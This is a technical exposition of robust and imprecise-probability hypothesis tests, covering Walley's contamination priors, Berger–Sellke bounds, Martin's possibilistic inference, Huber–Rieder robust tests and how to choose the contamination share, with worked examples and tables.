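Suppose someone draws marbles from a bag, replacing each one, and gets five that are not red and then a red one. If θ is the chance of red, the likelihood is proportional to θ(1−θ)⁵, whether she planned to make six draws or to stop at the first red marble. The p-value for the hypothesis that θ is at least 1/2 is 0.109 under the first plan and 0.031 under the second. A classical test at level 0.05 therefore rejects the hypothesis only under the second plan, even though the likelihood function is the same.

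Walley also wanted error control and stated five principles for it. The basic principle is that, for every α up to a limit δ0, the probability that the true parameter value gets a posterior upper probability of α or less should be at most α. He suggests δ0 = 0.1, because statisticians rarely treat p-values above 0.1 as evidence. The second principle extends this guarantee to hypotheses that contain many parameter values, so it limits the upper size of a test. Two more concern confidence sets. The last requires the same guarantee conditional on any ancillary statistic, a feature of the data whose distribution does not depend on the parameter, such as a sample size chosen by tossing a coin. For the methods he studies, the basic principle implies the other four.

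### Walley's theorem

Walley uses a contamination neighbourhood of a fixed prior Q instead of a neighbourhood of a model for the data. The set contains every mixture (1−ε)Q + εH, where H can be any prior. Walley proves that if ε is at least 1/(2−δ0), rejecting the null hypothesis when its posterior upper probability is at most α gives an upper size of at most α, for every α up to δ0. With δ0 = 0.1, ε must be at least 10/19, so the arbitrary prior H has more than half of the weight.

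To prove this, let f_θ(x) be the density of the data under θ, let m(x) be the average of these densities over Q, and let τ = ε/(1−ε). Putting all of H on θ makes θ as probable as possible, so its posterior upper probability is at least

τ·f_θ(x) / (m(x) + τ·f_θ(x)).

If the upper probability is at most α, then so is this fraction, and rearranging gives

f_θ(x) ≤ (α/(1−α)) · m(x)/τ.

Summing (or integrating) both sides over all the x that lead to rejection turns the left side into the probability of rejecting θ when it is true. On the right, m is an average of probability densities, so its total over these x is at most 1. The rejection probability is therefore at most (α/(1−α))/τ. The condition on ε makes 1/τ at most 1 − δ0, which is at most 1 − α, so the bound is at most α.

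The upper probability of a hypothesis with many parameter values is at least as large as that of each value. When the hypothesis is true, the test therefore rejects it only if it would also reject the true value, so the upper size is again at most α. The proof holds for any Q and any sampling model. The ratio m(x)/f_θ(x) is an e-variable against θ.

In the marble example, with Q uniform, the posterior upper probability that θ is at least 1/2 is 0.458 under either plan. It would be 0.112 with one red marble in 10 draws, and 0.042 with one in 12.

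Walley also applies the method to a clinical trial in which a new treatment succeeded for all 11 patients who received it and the control treatment failed for the only patient who received it. Statisticians disagreed about how to analyse the unusual design, and their p-values ranged from 0.00049 to 0.62. With a uniform prior, the posterior probability that the new treatment is no better than the control is 0.011. Walley's upper probability for the same hypothesis is 0.466, which seems reasonable with a single control patient.

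### An example that seemed to rule this out

Allan Birnbaum concluded in 1969 that no concept of evidence could satisfy even minimal versions of both the likelihood principle and error control. Walley takes a simplified version of Birnbaum's main example from David Cox and David Hinkley. The parameter is a whole number from 0 to 100, and the observation is a whole number from 1 to 100. Every observation is equally likely if the parameter is 0; otherwise, the observation always equals the parameter.

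Whatever x we observe, the parameter value x has likelihood 1 and the value 0 has likelihood 0.01, so the generalized likelihood ratio against 0 is always 100. A test that treats a ratio of 100 as strong enough evidence to reject will therefore always reject the value 0, even when it is the true value.

Walley points out that the problem comes from the generalized ratio, which uses whichever alternative turns out to fit the data best. The average likelihood over the 100 alternatives is 0.01, the same as for the value 0. With a uniform Q and ε = 10/19, the upper probability of the value 0 is 0.53 both before and after the observation, so the data provide no evidence against it.

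### What the principle costs

A smaller ε is enough if there are few parameter values. With r values and a uniform Q, Walley's condition becomes

ε ≥ (r − 2 + δ0) / ((r − 1)(2 − δ0)).

For δ0 = 0.1 this is 0.47 with ten values and only 1/19 with two. In the test of N(0,1) against N(1,1), the set then contains the priors that give the null a probability between 9/19 and 10/19, and the posterior upper probability of the null is

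1 / (1 + 0.9λ).

This is at most 0.05 when λ is at least 21.1, which requires x above 3.55 instead of 1.645. The power falls from 0.26 to 0.005, and the size from 0.05 to 0.0002.

The imprecision of the prior explains very little of this loss, since the test from a single prior that gives each hypothesis probability 1/2 requires λ to be at least 19 and has power 0.007. The main cause is the likelihood principle, which requires that if a ratio of 21 leads to rejection in one model, it does so in every model. Under the null, the chance that λ reaches 20 is at most 1/20, as for any e-variable. The chance equals 1/20 in some models, such as one where the alternative always produces an outcome that the null produces one time in 20. For the two normals it is only 0.0002, but lowering the cutoff for that reason would violate the likelihood principle.

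The gap in power between Walley's test and the classical test narrows with more data. With ten observations, Walley's test has power 0.73, compared with 0.94 for the classical test. Walley's guarantee also holds under every stopping rule.

### Smaller sets and undecided tests

Walley regains power by accepting a weaker form of error control while keeping the likelihood principle. For data with two possible outcomes, he uses the set of all beta(t, 1−t) priors with t between 0 and 1. A beta(a, b) prior works like a earlier successes and b earlier failures, so each prior in the set counts as one earlier draw with an unspecified result. Before any data, the probability of success on the next draw can be anything from 0 to 1. Walley calls such a set a near-ignorance model. Its intervals narrow as data accumulate, unlike those from the set of all priors.

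After the six marbles, the posterior probability that θ is at least 1/2 lies between 1/64 (0.016) and 7/64 (0.109). The upper end equals the p-value for six planned draws. Walley proves that this upper probability is at least as large as the p-value of a one-sided test under any monotone stopping rule. A rule is monotone if, whenever it stops at some numbers of red and other marbles, it also stops at any larger numbers. Both plans for the marbles are monotone, but stopping when one colour leads by five is not. For one red marble in 10 draws, the upper probability is 0.011, about a tenth of the 0.112 from the contamination neighbourhood.

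At α = 0.05, the priors in this set lead to different decisions about the six marbles. *Imprecise Dirichlet process with application to the hypothesis test* (Benavoli, Mangili and colleagues, 2014) presents a test that returns "indeterminate" in such cases. It tests whether measurements from one group, Y, exceed those from another, X, with probability above 1/2. Each prior is a Dirichlet process, a distribution over distributions, which acts like extra observations with total weight s. Across the set, these extra observations can take any values.

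The test declares Y better if the posterior probability that Y is better exceeds 0.95 under every prior in the set, decides against this hypothesis if it exceeds 0.95 under none of them, and is otherwise undecided. Benavoli and colleagues set s to about 0.41, so that one observation from each group halves the width of the interval for the expected probability that Y exceeds X. *Recent Trends in the Use of Statistical Tests* (2020), a review of methods for comparing optimisation algorithms, describes the same kind of prior set for ranking several algorithms at once.

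In simulations with 20 normal observations per group, the test was undecided in up to 18 per cent of samples, and this maximum occurred when Y was better by half a standard deviation. With 10 per group, the maximum was 30 per cent. In the undecided cases, the standard Mann–Whitney–Wilcoxon test, which compares the ranks of the two groups, rejected the null hypothesis about half the time, and Benavoli and colleagues conclude that the standard test was virtually guessing at random.

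This conclusion is too strong. With 20 observations per group, 18 per cent of samples were undecided when Y was better by half a standard deviation, but only 4.5 per cent were undecided when the groups had the same distribution. An undecided sample is therefore evidence that Y is better. Rejecting in half of these cases adds about 9 percentage points of power and only about 2 points of size. An undecided result is still useful to someone who can collect more data.

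### How small can the probability of a point null be?

The beta priors cannot be used to test whether θ is exactly 1/2, because they all give any single value probability zero. Testing a point null requires priors that give it positive probability. In 1987, James Berger and Thomas Sellke used sets of such priors to find how far the data can reduce the probability of the null.

Suppose the null says that a normal mean is 0, and the sample mean is z standard errors from 0. Every prior in the set gives the null probability 1/2 and can spread the other half over the other means in any way. The prior least favourable to the null puts that half on the observed mean, whose likelihood is exp(z²/2) times that of the null. The posterior probability of the null is therefore at least

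1 / (1 + exp(z²/2)).

The same reasoning gives a larger bound if the other half must follow a normal distribution centred at 0, with any variance.

| Two-sided p-value | z | Lowest probability of the null, any prior | Lowest, normal priors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1.645 | 0.205 | 0.412 |
| 0.05 | 1.960 | 0.128 | 0.321 |
| 0.01 | 2.576 | 0.035 | 0.133 |
| 0.001 | 3.291 | 0.0044 | 0.024 |

Anyone who starts with even odds on the null and observes a p-value of 0.05 must still give the null a probability of at least 0.128. A prior of this kind can lower the probability to 0.05 only if z is at least 2.43. The Bayes factor against the null is the average likelihood under the alternative divided by the likelihood under the null. Its largest possible value is exp(z²/2), which is 6.8 at z = 1.96.

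The first set of priors does not give a usable test. The half of the prior probability outside the null can lie on means far from the data, so the posterior upper probability of the null is 1 for every sample. Walley avoids this by keeping a fixed share of Q in every prior. His 95 per cent confidence intervals for a normal mean extend at least 2.45 standard errors on each side of the sample mean, instead of the usual 1.96.

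### P-values as upper probabilities

A p-value is a poor guide to the posterior probability of a point null. *An imprecise-probabilistic characterization of frequentist statistical inference* (Martin, 2021) instead interprets the p-value as an upper probability, a measure of how plausible the null is. *Possibilistic inferential models* (Martin, 2025) reviews the resulting theory, which in its basic form uses no prior.

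The first step is to rank the parameter values by their relative likelihood R(x,θ), the likelihood of θ divided by the largest likelihood of any value. The upper probability of a single value is then

π(θ) = P_θ( R(X,θ) ≤ R(x,θ) ),

the probability, if θ is true, of data that fit θ at least as badly as the observed data. This is an ordinary p-value. The upper probability of a hypothesis is the largest π(θ) among its members, and its lower probability is 1 minus the upper probability of its negation.

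For one observation of 2.2 from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, the hypothesis that the mean is 0 has upper probability 0.028. The hypothesis that the mean is between −0.5 and 0.5 has upper probability 0.089, which is the upper probability that the mean is 0.5. The mean therefore lies outside that interval with lower probability 0.911. These numbers come from a credal set of distributions for the unknown mean, which includes a distribution if it gives every 95 per cent confidence set from this method a probability of at least 0.95 and meets the same condition at every other confidence level.

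Martin requires the upper probabilities to be valid, meaning that the probability that a true hypothesis has an upper probability of α or less is at most α. Validity follows from the property of p-values, because the upper probability of a true hypothesis is at least π(θ) at the true θ. The argument also covers hypotheses that the statistician chooses after seeing the data.

No single posterior distribution from a continuous model can be valid for every hypothesis. Michael Balch, Martin and Scott Ferson proved in 2019 that any such posterior, however the statistician obtains it, tends to give high probability to some false hypotheses. For example, with a flat prior on a normal mean and one observation with variance 1, the posterior probability that the mean is more than 0.01 away from 0 is always above 0.99, even if the mean is 0.

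Martin uses a regression example to argue that this problem also affects nontrivial hypotheses. The true line has intercept 0.3 and slope 0.1, so it crosses zero at −3. In 1,000 simulated data sets of 25 points each, a standard Bayesian analysis often gave high probability to the false hypothesis that the crossing point was above −1.

Martin's method does not lose power as Walley's does. For N(0,1) against N(1,1), the upper probability of the null is the ordinary p-value whenever x is above 1/2, so the test is the classical one, with the same power. But the method violates the likelihood principle. For the marbles, the upper probability that θ is exactly 1/2 is 0.219 if six draws were planned and 0.031 if the plan was to stop at the first red.

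Martin (2023), in *A possibility-theoretic solution to Basu's Bayesian—frequentist via media*, proposes listing the stopping rules that could have produced the data and using the largest upper probability among them. For these two plans, the largest is 0.219. Walley's second method covers every stopping rule at once by dividing the likelihood of θ by the average likelihood m(x). With a uniform Q, it gives 0.656. A statistician can therefore choose how many stopping rules to guard against, but guarding against more of them reduces power.

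### What a partial prior adds

Martin argues that in most applications people know something about the parameter but not enough to specify a full prior. He therefore extends validity to sets of priors. Under every prior in the set, the probability that a hypothesis is true and is assigned an upper probability of at most α must be at most α.

Updating every prior in the set meets this condition. If the upper posterior probability of the hypothesis is at most α, so is its posterior probability under the correct prior. The chance that the hypothesis is both true and rejected is the average of that posterior probability over all samples, with zero for samples that don't lead to rejection, so it is also at most α.

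But this method can be very cautious. In the two-normal problem with p between 0.4 and 0.6, it rejects above 3.85 and has power 0.002. For a test of the null alone, the condition is only that p times the size be at most 0.05, so with p at most 0.6 the size can be as high as 0.083. The cutoff then falls to 1.38 and the power rises to 0.35, compared with 0.26 for the classical test. This gain depends on the prior range being correct, and the test rejects 8.3 per cent of true nulls.

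Martin's general construction uses the prior information twice, first to rank the parameter values and then to calibrate the ranking against the worst prior in the set. If the set contains every prior, the result is the p-value method.

### Objections from both sides

Bayesians have reason to object to the dependence on stopping rules, and they can also ask whether the upper and lower probabilities make sense as betting prices. Martin shows that, for any given data, someone who buys bets at the lower probabilities and sells them at the upper ones cannot be sure to lose. Walley's contamination method satisfies a stronger condition, which also covers how prices change when data arrive. Martin concedes that essentially the only way to meet this condition in full is to update every prior, but argues that his method keeps nearly all of the benefits.

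Martin also reports an objection from Cui and Hannig, who ask whether the gap between his lower and upper probabilities is too wide. Whenever the upper probability of a hypothesis is below 1, its lower probability is 0. Martin replies that there is no true posterior probability for the interval to contain, and that critics would have to produce narrower intervals and prove them valid. This answers any claim that the intervals are inaccurate, but a lower probability of 0 gives a decision-maker little guidance.

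Martin proves that, under mild conditions, every test that controls its error rates has a matching valid upper probability whose own test is at least as good. A Neyman–Pearson statistician can therefore reinterpret a test this way at no loss, and gains a measure of support for every other hypothesis about the parameter.

However, the matching upper probability may not be the one based on relative likelihood. For a normal observation of 1.7, the one-sided p-value for the hypothesis that the mean is at most 0 is 0.045, but Martin's likelihood-based upper probability is 0.089, because it ranks deviations in both directions alike. A statistician who wants the power of the one-sided test has to choose a different ranking before seeing the data. The matching theorem also does not cover randomised tests, such as Huber's best test for one observation with 5 per cent contamination.

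## What robustness costs in power and how large the set should be

Protecting a test against a whole set of distributions reduces its power, even when the data are clean. The loss depends on the size of the set, which the statistician has to choose.

### The cost in evidence

In the three-outcome example, a, b and c have probabilities (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) under the assumed null and (0.1, 0.3, 0.6) under the assumed alternative, and 10 per cent of the data may come from any distribution. We can measure the power lost to robustness by the drop in the growth rate, which is the expected log evidence per observation under the alternative. Dividing ln 20 (about 3.0) by the growth rate gives roughly how many observations are needed for evidence of 20 to 1.

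| Test | Data under the alternative | Expected log evidence | Observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | Clean | 0.896 | 3.3 |
| Robust | Worst contamination | 0.366 | 8.2 |
| Robust | Clean | 0.522 | 5.7 |
| Valid over the null set, aimed at P1 | Clean | 0.553 | 5.4 |

The robust test uses the ratios 0.35, 1 and 2.84 from the least favourable pair. The last test uses the numeraire for P1, which takes the values 0.19, 1.11 and 3.16. No other e-variable has a higher growth rate when the data come from P1. The sample sizes are slightly too low because the product usually jumps past 20. The exact averages for the first three rows are 4, 8.6 and 6.

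On clean data, robustness lowers the growth rate from 0.896 to 0.522. Most of this loss, from 0.896 to 0.553, comes from requiring a valid error rate under a contaminated null. The remaining 0.031 comes from protecting against a contaminated alternative. The robust test guarantees a growth rate of 0.366, whereas the rate of the test aimed at P1 can fall to 0.329.

The classical test is faster partly because it can exceed its nominal false rejection rate when the data are contaminated. If we stop and reject when the product of its ratios reaches 20, the probability of ever rejecting a true null is 0.028 with clean data but 0.124 under the worst contamination, well above the nominal 1/20. For the robust test, this probability is at most 0.044.

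The cost rises steeply with the contamination share ε:

| ε | Observations, worst contamination | Observations, clean data |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.05 | 5.1 | 4.4 |
| 0.10 | 8.2 | 5.7 |
| 0.20 | 28 | 11 |
| 0.30 | 473 | 47 |

At ε = 1/3 the two sets meet, and no sample is large enough.

### The cost in power

In this example, with a fixed number of observations, the classical and robust tests use the same statistic, the number of c's minus the number of a's, and differ only in the cutoff. For ten observations at level 0.05, the classical test always rejects when the difference is 0 or more and sometimes when it is −1. The robust test always rejects when the difference is 2 or more and sometimes when it is 1.

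| Ten observations | Classical | Robust |
|---|---|---|
| Size, clean data | 0.05 | 0.007 |
| Upper size | 0.19 | 0.05 |
| Power, clean data | 0.996 | 0.97 |
| Guaranteed power | 0.97 | 0.86 |

The robust test loses less than three percentage points of power on clean data, while the classical test can reject a true null almost four times as often as it should. The loss is small because the hypotheses are far apart and ten observations are enough to tell them apart. With a single observation, power on clean data is 0.30 for the classical test and 0.16 for the robust test.

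### Is the worst case too pessimistic?

Critics often call worst-case tests too pessimistic because a test designed for the hardest alternative does not exploit an easier one. Instance-optimal tests, such as those in *Beyond least-favorable distribution pairs*, therefore learn the alternative from the data.

The objection is strongest where the least favourable test ignores the data altogether. Rosen and Ura (2020), in *Finite Sample Inference for the Maximum Score Estimand*, show that this happens in Charles Manski's 1975 model of yes-or-no choices. Each person has a score, a weighted sum of observed characteristics, and says yes if the score plus an unobserved influence is at least zero. The model assumes only that the unobserved influence is equally likely to be positive or negative, so a person with a positive score says yes with probability at least 1/2, and a person with a negative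 score says yes with probability at most 1/2.

Suppose we test one set of weights against another. If the unobserved influences are large enough, everyone says yes with probability exactly 1/2, whatever the weights. This distribution belongs to both hypotheses, so it is both members of the least favourable pair. The likelihood ratio is then always 1, so the test rejects with probability α regardless of the data.

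A useful test still exists. Suppose the null weights give 100 people positive scores, but only 30 say yes. If each person says yes with probability at least 1/2, the probability of 30 or fewer yeses is at most 0.00004. A test that rejects when 41 or fewer say yes has upper size 0.044, and its power is 0.99 if the true probability is 0.3. Rosen and Ura combine many such comparisons and take the cutoff from simulated coin tosses, which controls the size for any number of observations. They also prove a lower bound on power that rises with the size of the violation.

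The guaranteed power of their test cannot exceed α either, because the hypotheses overlap. The maximin criterion therefore gives no reason to prefer it to a test that ignores the data and rejects with probability α. The criterion fails for these hypotheses, and comparing power at alternatives some distance from the null avoids the problem.

Fauß and colleagues accept that robust tests are sometimes too pessimistic. They say that a set must be large enough to contain the distributions of interest but small enough to have a meaningful worst case, and they call a test built on too large a set "over-robustified". In one of their examples, each density may lie anywhere between 0.7 and 3 times a normal density, and the robust likelihood ratio equals 1 for a wide range of observations. The false rejection rate is about 12.5 per cent if the test never rejects when the ratio is 1, and about 50.7 per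 cent if it always does.

Where the set is reasonable, they reply that the worst case is often quite ordinary, like the moderate outliers in Huber's least favourable pair. They also argue that a robust test should perform acceptably under every distribution in the set, and that designing for the worst case is only a means to that end. They give the example of a smoke detector that has to work for years in a dusty basement, so its sensitivity in the laboratory is irrelevant.

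*Robust Techniques for Signal Processing*, an earlier survey by Kassam and Poor (1984), gives a similar rule for when to use worst-case methods. They suit narrower uncertainty, while adaptive methods are better when the uncertainty is so large that the guaranteed performance would be unacceptable, provided there is enough time and data to adapt. The survey also explains why clipping need not be pessimistic. With normal noise the log likelihood ratio grows without limit as the observation grows, but if the real noise has exponential tails, the correct ratio is constant beyond a certain point, just as a clipped ratio is.

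### The radar experiment

Fauß and colleagues tested their argument on simulated data from a ground-penetrating radar, mounted on a vehicle to find buried objects such as unexploded bombs. The simulated area had a rough surface and nine targets. Five metal targets and one plastic one were buried 3 centimetres deep. Two plastic targets and one metal one lay on the surface. The radar took readings at 90 positions 0.33 metres apart. These gave an image of 1,153 by 721 pixels, and the radar produced ten more images as it moved closer. The test classified each pixel as target or clutter, meaning reflections from the ground.

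They compared three tests:

- The classical test used densities fitted to two training images, one with only targets and one with only clutter.
- The first robust test put a density band around these estimates, using the variation between resampled versions of the training data.
- The second robust test assumed 40 per cent contamination.

The evaluation scene included areas as rough as the training surface and areas of different roughness. All three tests had roughly the same detection rate, but both robust tests raised visibly fewer false alarms than the classical test, and the contamination test raised the fewest. The contamination test also marked smaller regions around two of the buried metal targets, and Fauß and colleagues advise against a larger ε because it would risk missing them.

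The experiment gives limited support to their claim that robust tests can replace classical ones at little extra effort. It covers one simulated scene, and they compare the tests by pictures of the decisions, without giving false alarm rates. A share as high as 40 per cent is also possible only when the hypotheses are very different. If both allow that share, the assumed distributions must be more than 2/3 apart in total variation for the sets to be disjoint.

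### Contamination that shrinks with the sample

More data reduce random error but not the effect of a fixed share of contamination. Suppose we clip standard normal observations at ±0.61 and average them. Contamination of 5 per cent can shift this average by about 0.03. The standard error is 0.05 with 100 observations and 0.005 with 10,000, so in the larger sample the shift is six times the standard error.

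With ε fixed at 5 per cent, the two hypotheses overlap if the shift in the mean is less than 0.13, and then no sample is large enough to distinguish them. Fauß and colleagues remark that distributional uncertainty almost disappears in very large samples, but learning the true distribution does not help if it belongs to both hypotheses.

This makes large-sample theory awkward. For a fixed alternative outside the reach of contamination, every sensible robust test has power close to 1. For an alternative that approaches the null, the two sets eventually overlap and no test is useful. Rieder (1978), in *A Robust Asymptotic Testing Model*, avoids both extremes by letting the neighbourhoods shrink as the sample grows. The contamination share is r/√n for a constant r, and the alternative approaches the null at the same rate. Ruckdeschel (2010) explains that the errors from contamination and from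 random variation then remain comparable as n grows.

For a test of N(0,1) against N(h/√n, 1), the best robust test in the limit adds up the observations after clipping them at ±b, where b solves

φ(b) − b(1 − Φ(b)) = r/h.

Here φ and Φ are the standard normal density and distribution function. The equation has a positive solution only if r is less than 0.399h, and otherwise the neighbourhoods overlap. Let σ be the standard deviation of a clipped observation. At level 0.05, the guaranteed power is Φ(hσ − 1.645), compared with Φ(h − 1.645) for the classical test on clean data. Clipping therefore affects the power in the same way as multiplying the shift by σ.

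With h = 3 and r = 0.5, b is 0.61 and σ is 0.50. On clean data, the classical test has power 0.91 and the robust test has power 0.68. The robust test's guaranteed power is 0.45. These values of h and r describe 10,000 observations with 0.5 per cent contamination and a shift of 0.03. For 100 observations with 5 per cent contamination and a shift of 0.3, Huber's clipping limits give a guaranteed power of about 0.38, so the approximation is somewhat too high. Víšek (1983), in *On Second Order Efficiency of a Robust Test*, studied more refined approximations and compared them with simulated error rates.

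Rieder proved that a test of this type is maximin in the limit among all tests, not just among those that sum a function of each observation. A statistician with 400 observations and 5 per cent contamination sets r = 0.05 × √400 = 1 and uses the limit as an approximation for that sample, so the shrinking share does not imply that larger data sets are cleaner.

### Choosing ε

The data being tested cannot determine ε. If outcome c is too common to fit the assumed null, the cause may be contamination or a true alternative, and the test is meant to distinguish between them. The statistician has to choose ε using other information or report the result for many values of ε.

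Known error rates are the most direct source for ε. Frank Hampel and colleagues' 1986 textbook on robust statistics puts the usual share of gross errors in routine data at 1 to 10 per cent. An audit of the records at hand is better. If a check of 200 similar records finds 4 errors, a 99 per cent upper confidence bound on the error rate is 5.7 per cent. If we set ε to this bound and test at level 0.04, the probability of a false rejection is at most 0.05, because the bound fails with probability at most 0.01.

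The reader can then conclude that the null is false or that something rare has happened, provided the audited records are typical. The choice of set also depends on the type of error. If every true value has at most a 5.7 per cent chance of being recorded wrongly, the distribution of the recorded data lies in the contamination neighbourhood. If some values are more error-prone and only the average rate is bounded, the statistician needs the larger total variation ball.

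Calibration data, which are known to come from the null, show how far the assumed null distribution is from the true one. Suppose 1,000 calibration readings in the three-outcome example give frequencies of 0.57, 0.29 and 0.14 instead of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The contamination fraction ε must be at least 5 per cent to produce these frequencies. If we allow for sampling error by using a 99 per cent lower bound for the frequency of each outcome, ε rises to about 14 per cent. A smaller calibration sample gives looser bounds, and therefore a larger set and a weaker test.

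A rejection then means that the new data differ from the null by more than the calibration error can explain, as long as conditions have not changed. In the radar experiment they had changed, and the band fitted to the training images did worse than the crude 40 per cent. Fauß and colleagues consider fitting such sets to training data an unsolved problem. One proposal they describe represents the uncertainty in the training data with a divergence ball, then puts a contamination neighbourhood around the ball's least favourable distribution.

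If only a range for ε is known, a compromise value can limit the loss. Rieder, Kohl and Ruckdeschel studied this for estimation in *The costs of not knowing the radius*, comparing each estimator's worst-case risk with the lowest possible risk for the true radius. When nothing is known about the radius, the best compromise for estimating the centre of a normal distribution has a risk at most 18.1 per cent above the minimum. The excess can reach 57.1 per cent for the most robust estimator.

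The statistician can also leave the choice of ε to the reader by reporting the smallest ε at which the test no longer rejects, as with the tolerance factor for total variation balls. Suppose ten observations in the three-outcome example contain five c's, two b's and three a's, so there are two more c's than a's. The largest p-value over the null set is 0.0025 without contamination, 0.026 with 10 per cent and 0.05 with about 14 per cent. Only readers who are sure that less than about 14 per cent of the data are bad can reject the null at level 0.05.

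This report needs no correction for trying many values of ε, because the null sets are nested. If the true share is 10 per cent, the report is misleading only when the test at 10 per cent wrongly rejects, which happens with probability at most 0.05. A reader still needs an audit, calibration data or experience with similar records to judge whether 14 per cent contamination is plausible.
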